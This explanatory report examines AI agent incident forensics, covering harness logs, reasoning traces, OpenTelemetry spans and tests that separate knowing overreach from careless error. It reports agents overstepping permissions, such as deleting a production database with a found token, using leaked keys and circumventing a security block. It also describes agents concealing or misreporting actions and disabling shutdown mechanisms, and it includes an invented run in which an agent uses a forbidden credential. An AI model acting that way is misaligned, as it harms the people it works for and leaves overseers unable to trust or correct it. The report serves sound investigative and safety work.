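# What AI Agent Logs Record and What Diagnosing Agent Misbehavior Requires

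## Agent runs, the records they leave and two explanations of a bad action

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database client, and reading what they return. Companies use agents to write software and for many other tasks, often on real machines with real permissions. Sometimes an agent does something it had no permission to do, such as deleting a file unrelated to its task or logging in with a password nobody gave it. Investigators then have some record of what happened and want to know whether the agent saw the limit and crossed it anyway, or went wrong without noticing.

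Some researchers call this kind of inquiry model forensics. So far they have mostly practiced it on test environments that they built themselves and can run as often as they like. *Model Incrimination*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, used six such environments. A company investigating a real incident has only the records its systems happened to keep.

### The agent loop

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It builds the model's input, executes its tool calls and usually writes the log. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Agents generally share the same basic cycle.

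A run is one agent's work on one task, from first instruction to final report. It begins when somebody types a request. The harness sends the request as part of a list that also contains instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for approval, any standing instructions the user keeps in files, and the current working directory. Everything the model receives as input at one step is its context. In Codex, the harness supplies the tool definitions and the instructions, while OpenAI's server adds its own system message and decides the order of the first items. Users therefore can't find out everything the model received by rereading what they typed.

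The model then generates text. Many current models begin with a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), which is text a model writes for itself before it acts. Next, the model writes either a message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the context and queries the model again with the longer input. This loop can run for hundreds of tool calls, and it ends when the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool call. If the context grows too long before then, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which is called compaction.

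A tool call returns text, but it can also have side effects, which are any changes it makes beyond returning that text. A command that rewrites ten thousand database rows may return only one line. Bolin points out that a coding agent's real output is often the code it leaves on the machine, although every turn ends with a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". That message ends the loop, and nothing in the loop checks it against the state of the machine.

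Software also does not enforce every written limit on an agent. Codex describes its file and network permissions to the model in words and enforces them with a sandbox (a restricted area for running commands), but the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. An instruction to leave a certain database alone may exist only as a sentence in the context. An agent can then break it without triggering an error, and the log will look like that of a normal run.

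### The records and their holders

Four parties can have evidence about a run. The model developer trains the model and usually serves it. The harness vendor writes the software around the model, and the deployer puts the agent to work. The fourth party, such as a database host or a web shop, owns the system the agent acts on. One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does with Codex.

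*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists in detail what an investigator might need, from system prompts to the contents of a shopping cart before, during and after the agent used it. The main records are regrouped below by who is likely to hold them.

| Record | What it contains | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Messages, tool calls and tool outputs, in order | Harness vendor or deployer; the model developer while it retains requests |
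| Reasoning trace | The text the model wrote before acting | Model developer; other parties may have only a summary |
| Harness logs | How the harness built the input, what its filters did, errors | Harness vendor, or the deployer if the harness runs locally |
| Telemetry | Operation names, times, token counts, errors, often without message content | Deployer, or its monitoring supplier |
| Environment snapshot | A saved copy of files, services and permissions | Deployer, if anyone made one |
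| Records of the system acted upon | Requests received, credentials presented, changes made | Owner of that system |
| Versions and settings | Model version, sampling settings, change logs | Model developer and harness vendor |

In an incident in April 2026, four companies each held part of these records. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses, and a coding agent deleted its production database, the one that served real customers. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment (a copy of the system for trying things out) when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched the code, found an access token in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete a storage volume along with the backups. Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the harness, and Railway hosted the data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database.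 Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab on Railway's blog, includes the deletion command, which consists of an address, a token and an instruction to delete a volume by its identifier. The command is good evidence of what happened and under which authority, but it doesn't show why the agent did it, and Railway had no way to see the agent's reasoning.

A deployer may also have a record it can't read. OpenAI's server returns reasoning to the Codex harness as a summary plus an encrypted block. Some customers have an agreement under which OpenAI stores none of their data, and for them, Bolin explains, OpenAI keeps only the decryption key. The customer can't decrypt the block, and OpenAI can do so only when the customer sends it back. A provider may also delete its records before a deployer discovers the damage. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for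 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, lists the message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum needed to reproduce an incident. According to the post, even these may not be enough if the agent interacted with live outside services, because those services will have changed since.

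### Knowing overreach and careless error

Even a complete transcript that shows a bad action doesn't explain it, because the same action can have quite different causes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes the main alternatives using terms from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. A bad action is misalignment if the system "knew it violated user intent, but proceeded anyways", and a mistake if the system "caused harm without realizing it".

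Two narrower terms are more useful for an agent working under instructions. Knowing overreach means that the agent recognizes that an action is outside its permissions and takes it anyway, usually for the sake of the task. Careless error means that the agent works competently but does not notice the limit it crosses or the harm it does. For example, it may run correct commands in a sensible order on the wrong machine.

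Shah and colleagues deliberately use a wide definition of what a model "knows". They ask whether the harm came from an intrinsic reason, a factor the system could in principle predict, even if the model could not put it into words and researchers could detect it only by training a probe (a small classifier) on the model's internal activations. Extrinsic reasons lie in surroundings the system had no information about, as when an assistant jokes about death to a user who, unknown to the assistant, is at a funeral. On this definition, a bias left over from training counts as knowledge. Knowing overreach requires more, because the agent must have registered the limit during the run. An agent that had the decisive line in its context but never used it is harder to classify. Under the wide definition this is arguably misalignment, because the information was available to the system. Under the narrower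 terms it is a careless error, which seems to me closer to what an investigator is asking.

Ezell and colleagues divide failures more finely, into those of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution, and stress that these labels describe flaws in behavior without implying a human-like mind. A careless error can be a failure of observation (the agent misses the line that names the machine) or of understanding (it reads the line but doesn't connect it with the prohibition). Knowing overreach is a failure of decision-making. The forensics post questions this whole vocabulary. A model might hold a belief at one point in its text and lack it at another, in which case there is no clear answer to whether it knew. The post instead treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain behavior across many situations. If that is right, a single run is weak evidence of a motive whatever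 the log contains, and an investigator will want to see what the agent does when the situation changes slightly.

The diagnosis matters because each explanation calls for a different repair. The post gives the example of an agent that deletes the code monitoring it. If the agent was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the agent meant to get rid of the monitoring, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs something sturdier and more expensive. Shah and colleagues make a similar distinction. To deal with mistakes, they recommend more capable systems, automatic checks on actions before they take effect, deployment in stages, and keeping AI out of settings with extreme stakes. To deal with misalignment, they rely on better oversight during training,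 backed up by monitoring and access control that treat the model as an untrusted insider.

In a small incident, the immediate fix may well be the same under either explanation, such as taking the stray password out of the file. But a company that concludes its agent knowingly overstepped also has reason to review the agent's other work and to expect trouble the next time the agent meets an obstacle.

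Investigators have some reason to start from the innocent explanation. The forensics post lists ten cases of alarming behavior for which researchers found a benign explanation. In one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro broke an instruction to use only a specified tool after that tool had become corrupted, and the behavior disappeared once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed. The cases were selected by people arguing that benign explanations are common, so the list can't show how often they apply. A benign explanation also doesn't always mean that the agent was unaware it was misbehaving. In another case on the list, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used overly aggressive methods that seemed to stem from excessive zeal for the user's goals. A zealous agent may knowingly overstep in order to help, and an approval filter might not stop that.

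### An invented run

This example is invented but borrows from the PocketOS case. A software company asks an agent to get the tests for a new release to pass. The instructions forbid the agent to touch the production database. The company has a staging database for testing.

1. The agent runs the tests. Several fail because the new code expects a database column under a new name.
2. It writes a migration, a script that changes a database's structure, and tries to apply it. The database refuses the write, because the agent's credential allows reading only.
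3. It searches the project and finds a second credential in a configuration file, under the label "release_db".
4. It runs the migration with this credential. The command returns one line reporting success.
5. It points the tests at the same database, and they pass.
6. It reports that it has updated the database structure and that all tests pass. The report does not mention the second credential.

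The second credential belonged to production. The live service still runs the old code, which looks for the column under its old name, so the service starts to fail.

One explanation is that the agent had worked out whose credential it was. It knew about the prohibition but used the credential anyway because the tests would not pass otherwise, then left it out of its report to hide what it had done. The other explanation is that the agent took the refused write for an ordinary configuration fault and "release_db" for the staging credential it should have had from the start. It did not consider the prohibition because it did not think it was working near production, and it left the credential out of its report because the detail seemed too minor. The commands and the final message are identical in both cases. There is also an intermediate possibility, in which the agent suspects that the credential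 might be production's and doesn't check.

An investigator learns little by asking the agent why it acted. After the PocketOS deletion, the company's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself, and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* quotes the reply. It opens with "I violated every principle I was given", which sounds like an admission of knowing overreach, and ends by saying the agent had not understood what it was doing, which sounds like careless error. The model wrote both statements after the deletion, in answer to a question that presupposed it was at fault. Crane's account makes ignorance more believable. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports him saying that the company had created the token for managing web domains and had no idea it could also delete production data. If the token's owner didn't know, the agent may not have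 known either, though it had still gone looking for a token that nobody gave it for the job.

A researcher who controlled the whole set-up of the invented run could clearly label the second credential as belonging to production, rerun the agent and see whether it still used that credential. The software company has a transcript, the database's own log and perhaps a summary of the agent's reasoning. Different parties hold these records, and nobody kept them to find out why the agent acted as it did. Which tests can distinguish knowing overreach from careless error using records like these?

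## Tests that separate knowing overreach from careless error

Researchers can usually be more confident about what an agent did than about why it did it. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) rates both kinds of confidence for incidents that came to light between February and September 2026. Most entries in its table are rated high for confidence that an autonomous agent performed the action. Only one, a set of economic experiments in which pricing agents colluded, is rated high for confidence in the explanation. The paper reserves that rating for explanations supported by a controlled comparison or independent corroboration.

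An explanation of the same facts can also change. In four incidents, Anthropic's models reached real companies' systems during hacking exercises. In July 2026, Anthropic knew of three and blamed them more on the test software and how people had run it than on the models' alignment, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, as Lemieux and Abouzeid recount, the company judged that the models had reached that belief through biased reasoning.

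The eight tests below approach the question of why from different sides.

| Test | Records an investigator needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Was the limit in view? | The full context at the moment of the action, including files and tool outputs |
| 2. Did the agent register the limit? | The reasoning trace, and any messages that mention the limit |
| 3. Did it foresee the effect? | The reasoning trace, and whatever the agent had read about the system |
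| 4. Did it weigh permitted alternatives? | The reasoning trace, and a list of the tools, permissions and contacts it had |
| 5. What did it do after something blocked it? | Tool calls in order, with arguments, error messages and times |
| 6. Did it conceal anything? | Tool calls, file histories, and logs the agent could not edit |
| 7. Did its final report disclose the action? | The report, and an independent record of the actions |
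| 8. Does the behavior recur, and does it shift with incentives or clearer instructions? | Other runs of the same model version, or everything needed to run the incident again |

### Awareness of the limit and the effect

In the invented run, the instructions banned the agent from touching the production database. But the agent could apply the ban only if something in its context also linked "release_db" to production, such as a server name containing "prod" in the configuration file. An investigator therefore needs both the instructions and the files as the agent read them.

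An agent may not use the decisive line even when it is in the context. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) audits 100 failed task attempts by twelve models. In 21 of them, a check the agent ran printed the violation, but the agent made no edit in response across all four of its submissions. In another 25, the agent replaced a rule in the project's documentation with one of its own and defended its own version from one submission to the next. An investigator can't tell whether these agents were defiant or inattentive just from knowing that the evidence was in the context.

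The best evidence that an agent noticed a limit is a sentence about it in the reasoning trace just before the action. One trace from the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face contains "arguably unauthorized... Yet goal solution", which Lemieux and Abouzeid classify as recognizing a norm and then putting the goal first. They point out that an agent writes its reasoning before it acts, whereas human offenders explain themselves afterward. They still treat the reasoning as the agent's account of its behavior, which may not match what drove it.

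An agent that acknowledges a rule may still break it by mistake. The agent in the invented run might write "I must not touch production" at the first step and still mistake "release_db" for the staging database at the fourth. Its statement would show that it had read the ban, but not that it saw the ban applied to this credential. An agent may also overreach knowingly without acknowledging it in the log. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from the grader but left that reasoning out of its scratchpad.

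Without a reasoning trace, investigators often can't tell whether an agent knowingly overreached or made a careless error. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Copilot may have failed to distinguish those instructions from the user's, or it may have recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. The public information is consistent with both explanations. Ezell and colleagues list seven kinds of activity log but link only three to errors of this sort: reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and metadata such as times.

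Researchers can use traces to sort failures on a large scale, but someone still has to interpret the traces. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) classifies more than 3,600 failures. In one category, agents redefine the goal at the start without recognizing that they have departed from it. In another, they submit output despite explicit evidence that it is wrong. A language model assigned these labels, so they reflect its interpretation of the traces and don't independently measure what the agents knew.

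An agent may also know about a limit and misjudge the effect of crossing it. In the hacking exercises, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. An agent that believes it is in a simulation can break into a real system without expecting to harm anyone. TechSpot reports that Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it recognized that the system was probably real, while an internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was not part of the exercise. Even so, Opus 4.7 may have seen the effect and misunderstood the limit, because Lemieux and Abouzeid add that it treated being able to reach the company's system as authorization to attack it.

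In the invented run, the agent might instead know that the database is production and wrongly expect that renaming a column would do no harm. That would be both knowing overreach and a careless error, and an investigator could not tell this from the outage alone.

An agent's stated beliefs about harm may also be convenient for it. While attacking real systems, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In follow-up experiments, it was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

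### Conduct around the limit

If an agent considers a permitted route and rejects it, it has probably noticed that the route it took instead is questionable. The agent in the invented run could have asked for a staging credential that allowed writing, or it could have stopped and reported the refused write. A trace that reads "asking would take too long" would suggest that it knowingly overreached. An agent that never considers asking is harder to judge, because it may have carelessly missed the problem or been too zealous to stop and think.

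The investigator also has to check whether the agent could have completed the task within its permitted scope. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking evaluation in July 2026. Misconfigured prompts had left some agents with no solution inside the permitted scope. Some agents with correct instructions also took unsanctioned actions, so the misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the behavior.

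The reasons an agent lists may not show which reason mattered. In a post about model forensics, Aditya and Gerson describe asking the language model Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company whose main client used its product to surveil an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed the problem to investors in the email. It cited many motives at once. When the researchers removed the ethical content from the documents, the rate fell to 35%. This was by far the largest effect of any single change, although ethics was not the reason the model cited most often.

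Ordinary logs better capture how an agent responds to an obstacle. The research organization Transluce found a case in which a security service blocked an agent from downloading a public dataset from an Australian health agency. Within minutes, the agent probed the site for a vulnerability. It then retrieved the same file from one of the agency's test servers. The order and timing of the requests suggest that the agent treated the block as something to get around.

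But agents retry after ordinary faults too. In another of Transluce's cases, an agent sent 12 probes to a public data site after a malformed query, so the obstacle was apparently the agent's own mistake. To distinguish a prohibition from a malfunction, investigators need the error message, and even that may be ambiguous. In the invented run, the write could have been refused because the agent wasn't allowed to make the change or because someone had given it the wrong credential.

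Concealment is strong evidence of awareness, but not necessarily of awareness from the start. In the AISI evaluation, an agent invented several identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It plainly knew by then that it had something to hide, but the edits alone don't prove that it knew when it began. An agent may also conceal an honest mistake. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, instances of the model wrote compaction summaries that included instructions to hide mistakes. One proposed to invent historical data and "be transparent only if asked".

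An agent that knowingly breaks a rule has overstepped even if it says so. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals and treats misalignment without covertness as a related behavior. An agent that discloses its violation therefore isn't scheming in this sense.

*Model Incrimination* tested whether a model knew it was overreaching, but could argue only from an absence of evidence. The model, Kimi K2 Thinking, sometimes bypassed a code check because fixing the errors would take effort. Researchers let it choose how broadly a reviewer would look at its work, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains. If it were trying to hide the shortcut, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after cheating, but it never did. It may not have thought it was doing anything wrong, but it may also have suspected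 a test, found the choice confusing, or been unwilling to go as far as a cover-up.

Investigators can compare an agent's final report with its actions. On May 15, 2026, an internal OpenAI model was trying to find county earnings data. When the normal route failed, it tried disposable email addresses, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for leaked access keys and logged in with one. That also failed. It then gave nine values and falsely claimed to have copied them from a chart on the website. A false statement is stronger evidence of knowing overreach than an omission, since reports leave out most of what an agent does. Even so, Lemieux and Abouzeid have low confidence in any explanation of why this model acted as it did.

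In the invented run, the agent admits the change to the database in its report but leaves out the second credential. That omission is suspicious if the agent normally mentions every configuration file it uses, but means little if its reports are always two lines long.

### Recurrence

Repeating a run under changed conditions can separate explanations that fit a single transcript equally well. In one set of experiments, models working on math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They stopped once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, which suggests they had been confused. Kimi K2 Thinking's shortcuts instead varied with the effort required, becoming steadily rarer as the researchers reduced the number of errors it had to fix.

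Clearer instructions may also restrain an agent that understood the limit all along. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added signs that the attack was unauthorized. Perhaps it hadn't realized without those signs that it lacked permission, or perhaps it knew but took advantage of the limit being vague. Researchers would have to vary the wording and the incentive separately to tell which explanation is right.

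### METR's two scales

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has applied some of these tests in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which listed 44 incidents by June 2026 and graded each for overreach and deception. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence.

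A grader cannot apply either scale to a log that records commands but no instructions, reasoning or reports. To score overreach, the grader needs to know what the user intended and have some reason to think the agent knowingly went beyond it, so the first two tests must already have been answered. To score deception, the grader needs a record of the agent's actions to compare with what it told the user, and a reason to think that a false or missing statement served to avoid detection.

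METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 incidents. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its transcripts or other logs.

These figures don't measure how often misbehaving agents act knowingly, because METR collected only incidents in which the agent's steps were clearly against the user's intention. Eighteen incidents came from METR's own evaluations, where staff found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and picked the most interesting examples. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models), and companies shared the last two anonymously. METR warns that many public accounts contain too little information to grade easily.

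The scores also measure severity rather than certainty, so an incident can score high on overreach even when there is little evidence that the agent knew what it was doing. METR sorts incidents into four tiers by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier, scoring overreach by how hard a human would have found it to do the same thing and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the incidents came from Opus 4.7's own system card.

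### Combining the evidence

An investigator can make the strength of the evidence explicit by using odds. The prior odds are the odds of knowing overreach against careless error before considering a particular finding. The likelihood ratio is how often the finding occurs in knowing cases divided by how often it occurs in careless ones. The rule for combining them is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

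The numbers in this example and the table are invented. Suppose there is one knowing case for every four careless ones, so the prior odds of knowing overreach are 1:4. Suppose also that the trace contains an acknowledgment of the ban in 60% of knowing cases and 5% of careless ones. The likelihood ratio is then 60/5, or 12, so finding an acknowledgment raises the odds to 12:4, or 3:1. This raises the probability of knowing overreach from 20% to 75%. The table shows the effect of this and other findings, each taken alone.

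| Finding | Knowing cases | Careless cases | Likelihood ratio | Odds, starting from 1:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace acknowledges the ban | 60% | 5% | 12 | 3:1 |
| Agent retries by another route after a refusal | 50% | 25% | 2 | 1:2 |
| Complete trace, no acknowledgment | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | about 1:10 |
| Nobody recorded the trace, for unrelated reasons | same rate | same rate | 1 | 1:4 |

The retry pattern is twice as common in knowing overreach as in careless error, but on its own it still leaves careless error twice as likely. In the last two rows, a complete trace with no mention of the ban is evidence of carelessness, but a missing trace doesn't change the odds if the provider deleted every trace after 30 days.

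A missing trace is evidence if the reason it is missing is related to the cause of the incident. Suppose agents that knowingly overstep sometimes switch off logging, and the trace is missing in 40% of knowing cases and 10% of careless ones. The missing trace then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds of knowing overreach from 1:4 to 1:1. The investigator therefore has to find out why the trace is missing before deciding how much weight to give its absence.

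To combine the acknowledgment with the retry pattern, the investigator multiplies the two ratios and gets 6:1. This assumes that the two findings are independent within each explanation. Among knowing cases, agents that acknowledge the ban must retry as often as those that don't, and the same must hold among careless cases. The assumption easily fails, since a single sentence such as "production is off limits, but staging won't let me write" could count both as registering the ban and as weighing an alternative. Multiplying the two full ratios would then count that sentence twice. To avoid this, the investigator should calculate the second ratio only from cases that already show the first finding.

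Researchers usually have no independent knowledge of a model's motive, so Aditya and Gerson recommend looking for agreement between methods that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. In the invented run, comparing the database's own log with the agent's trace would be a better check than comparing two readings of the trace.

The diagnosis also depends on the prior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects benign explanations, which are one reason for a low prior on knowing overreach, and adds that sensational coverage has made new claims less credible. Knowing overreach can still be diagnosed with a low prior, but one moderately suspicious finding won't be enough.

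The rates are harder to obtain. If 20% of careless cases contained an acknowledgment, rather than 5%, finding one in the trace would bring the odds only to 3:4. METR's collection leaves out careless cases, so it can't be used to estimate their rate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 698 incidents among more than 183,000 transcripts shared on the social network X, but people tend to share transcripts that alarm them.

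Researchers could estimate the rates from pairs of runs with a known cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a rough attempt, using a test in which an agent has to pay back a friend. In one run, the model also had a hidden task to send the money to an address one letter different from the friend's. In the other, the model did only the ordinary task, and the researchers then edited its context so that the lookalike address appeared throughout. Both runs contain the same wrong payment, but a reliable method should incriminate the model with the hidden task and clear the other.

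The calculation also compares only two explanations, and an agent that suspects the credential might belong to production but doesn't check fits neither well. Anthropic uses the term recklessness for persisting despite likely harm, and an investigator who takes this possibility seriously should give it its own prior and rates.

### Whether models have motives

All of this assumes that knowing overreach is a real category, which some researchers doubt. According to the warning-shot post, one part of a model might drive a behavior while another part represents a negative judgment of it. The underlying language model may also influence what the agent writes in ways that the assistant character it plays can't access. If Claude blackmails someone in a test, Claude may not be unethical in general. A skeptic can conclude that the 60% in the calculation has no clear meaning, because nobody can say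 which runs count as knowing.

The post defines a motive as a simple factor that helps explain behavior across situations, so a model can have one without having anything like a human intention. An agent with a strong drive to finish its task should cross limits more often when the permitted route is difficult. Labeling the credential more clearly shouldn't be enough to stop that agent, but it should help one that merely confuses two databases. Researchers can test both predictions without settling what the model experiences or believes.

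This answers much of the objection, but one simple factor may not always explain the behavior. When Aditya and Gerson changed who would receive the funding email, disclosure ranged from 88% for the company's board to 11% for landlords. Concern about human rights alone would have predicted more even rates. Disclosure fell to about 3% only when they removed several factors together. They conclude that they can sometimes find a decisive factor when there is one, but that this is much harder in more complex settings.

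A drive to finish the task seems to be the best explanation for most incidents so far. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to complete the task or appear to, and knew of no egregious bid for long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes a similar view of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, that it tried to solve the user's task "by unwanted means" and had no unrelated hidden goal. Transformer replies that researchers have worried about exactly this kind of failure for decades. The company in the invented run could look for this drive in its existing logs by finding other runs in which a database refused a write and counting how often the agent looked for another credential.

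## What standard telemetry records of an agent's actions

The company in the invented run has to search whatever its monitoring system saved to find other runs in which a database refused a write. That data may follow the formats of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes telemetry from different programs. OpenTelemetry records each timed operation as a span. The spans of one run form a tree, called a trace, that shows which operation started which. The project's conventions for generative AI specify the names of these spans and the facts, called attributes, that software should attach to them.

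### Spans for agents, models and tools

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an `invoke_agent` span, which covers an entire agent invocation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds a span for each model call and another, `execute_tool`, for each tool call.

Software that follows the conventions always records the required attributes. It must record some others only under certain conditions, such as the type of error when an operation fails. It should normally record recommended attributes, but records opt-in attributes only if someone turns them on. The table lists the main attributes at each level.

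| Span | Required | Required under a condition | Recommended | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | Operation name, provider | Agent name and version, conversation identifier, requested model, error type | Model that answered, token counts, sampling settings | System instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions |
| Model call | Operation name, provider | Conversation identifier, requested model, random seed, error type | Model that answered, token counts, sampling settings | System instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions |
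| `execute_tool` | Operation name | Error type | Tool name, type and description, call identifier | Arguments, result |

A tool span can meet these requirements while recording little more than that some tool ran. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.41 of the conventions tightened them slightly by requiring the tool's name in the span's name. But a name such as "shell" covers everything from listing a folder to deleting a database. None of the three spans has an attribute for the credential an agent used or the permissions it had.

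A tool call may also leave no span. Application code often executes tools directly, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for any calls that automatic instrumentation doesn't cover. If they haven't, the call won't appear in the trace, so an investigator can't conclude from a missing span that the agent made no tool call.

### Why content is off by default

Software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless a user opts in. Messages are likely to contain personal data, system instructions may be sensitive, and both can be large. Storing them can be expensive or create regulatory duties, and a company may want its engineers to see how fast a service responds without being able to read what customers wrote.

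Tool arguments and results carry a similar warning. The deletion command in the PocketOS incident contained an access token, so a log that saved the command would also have saved a token that gave access to the company's data. For tool definitions, the only stated reason is their size.

Companies that want the content can put it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for settings such as testing before release. For production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span. The document doesn't yet define a common format for that reference and has only a to-do note about it. An investigator may therefore have both the trace and the stored messages but no standard way to match them.

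Even with message capture on, the record may differ from what the model received. The software may let users filter or truncate messages, and monitoring services limit the size of each value. Companies can also install code that edits messages before the software records them. Removing a password does little harm to an investigation, but truncating a long configuration file could remove the line that identifies a server as production. An investigator could then wrongly conclude that the agent never saw that line. Investigators therefore need to know the capture settings as well as the captured text.

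### Whether the conventions are finished

Web pages from 2026 give different accounts of the conventions' status. OpenTelemetry, the project behind them, gave them the status "Development" before they moved elsewhere, and promised to update its transition plan before marking them stable. The few stable attributes in these spans, such as the error type and the server address, aren't specific to AI. Business Tech Navigator, by contrast, describes a release that standardizes how model requests, planning loops and tool calls appear in a trace.

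The old pages now hold only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, which directs readers to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026. As of August 21, the new repository was still labeled "Development" and had no official release. The conventions were unfinished, but companies could already use them.

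Attribute names keep changing, which can mislead an investigator. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and reorganized how traces store chat history. According to Greptime, the earlier design produced a separate event for each message, which made long conversations hard to query. Software built for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep using the old names until a user switches it to the new ones, so two logs from the same week can store the same fact under different names. A company that searches for only one name will miss runs and underestimate how often a behavior recurs.

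Version 1.41 also added a count of reasoning tokens. This count can show that a model generated a lot of reasoning before an action, but not what the reasoning was about.

### The invented run in telemetry

Suppose the agent in the invented run uses a shell tool and a file search tool, and every call produces a span. The table shows what data the company would have under the default settings and what capturing content would add. The durations are invented.

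| Step | Default spans | Added by content capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Runs the tests | Model call; `shell`, 41 seconds, no error | The ban on touching production; the test command; the failures that name the missing column |
| 2. Tries to apply the migration | Model call; `shell`, 1 second, no error | The migration script; the database's refusal |
| 3. Finds a second credential | Model call; `search`, under 1 second, no error | The search terms; the lines of the configuration file around "release_db" |
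| 4. Runs the migration | Model call; `shell`, 3 seconds, no error | The command with the second credential; the line reporting success |
| 5. Runs the tests again | Model call; `shell`, 39 seconds, no error | The address of the database; the passing tests |
| 6. Reports | Model call that ends without a tool request | The final message |

The default spans show nothing unusual. They omit even the refused write, because the shell worked properly and returned the database's refusal as ordinary text. A dedicated database tool might have produced an error type, but that could be as general as a status code and leave the cause unclear.

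Even with content capture on, an investigator who looks only at the tool spans can miss an error. OpenTelemetry defines a tool's result as what the tool returns when execution succeeds, so the span may not contain the text of a failure. That text should still appear in the input messages of the next model call.

The two versions support very different parts of the eight tests.

| Test | Default spans | With content capture |
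|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the limit in view? | No | Yes, if the messages are complete |
| 2. Did the agent register the limit? | No | Only if it mentioned the limit in text the provider returned |
| 3. Did it foresee the effect? | No | Partly: what it had read about the database, and any expectation it stated |
| 4. Did it weigh permitted alternatives? | No | Partly: which tools it had, and any alternatives it wrote about |
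| 5. What did it do after something blocked it? | Only the order and timing of calls, possibly without the block | Yes |
| 6. Did it conceal anything? | No | Partly: commands that edited or deleted records, but not the resulting state of the files |
| 7. Did its final report disclose the action? | No | Yes, for actions that went through recorded tools |
| 8. Does the behavior recur or shift? | Other runs of the same model version, without a way to pick out similar ones | Other runs with a similar refusal; testing a changed instruction still takes a rerun |

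With the default spans, the company can't search for refused writes. It could list every run that used the shell several times, but that list would probably include most of its runs. If it turned on content capture, it could search the tool outputs for refusals and check whether the agent then looked for another credential.

Missing content, like a missing reasoning trace, is evidence only if it is missing for a reason connected to the incident, such as someone turning off capture for that run alone.

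Content capture helps least with the second test, which may be the most important. Even complete messages don't show that the agent connected the ban with "release_db" unless it wrote about the connection, and some providers withhold that text.

### Gateways and harnesses

The contents of telemetry also depend on where a company collects it. Some companies send all their model requests through a gateway, a service that forwards them to the model providers. Wang points out that a gateway can record which model answered, how long it took and how many tokens it used, but not local tool calls or requests that bypass the gateway. A gateway that saves full requests would still capture many tool outputs, because the agent includes them in its next model request. It would miss the output of the last tool call if the run crashed before the agent sent that next request.

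Vendors also choose different defaults. TrueFoundry's gateway includes inputs and outputs in the spans it exports by default, but it has an option that removes them and leaves token counts, response times and model details. Two companies can therefore both export OpenTelemetry traces when only one of them has a record of what its agents did.

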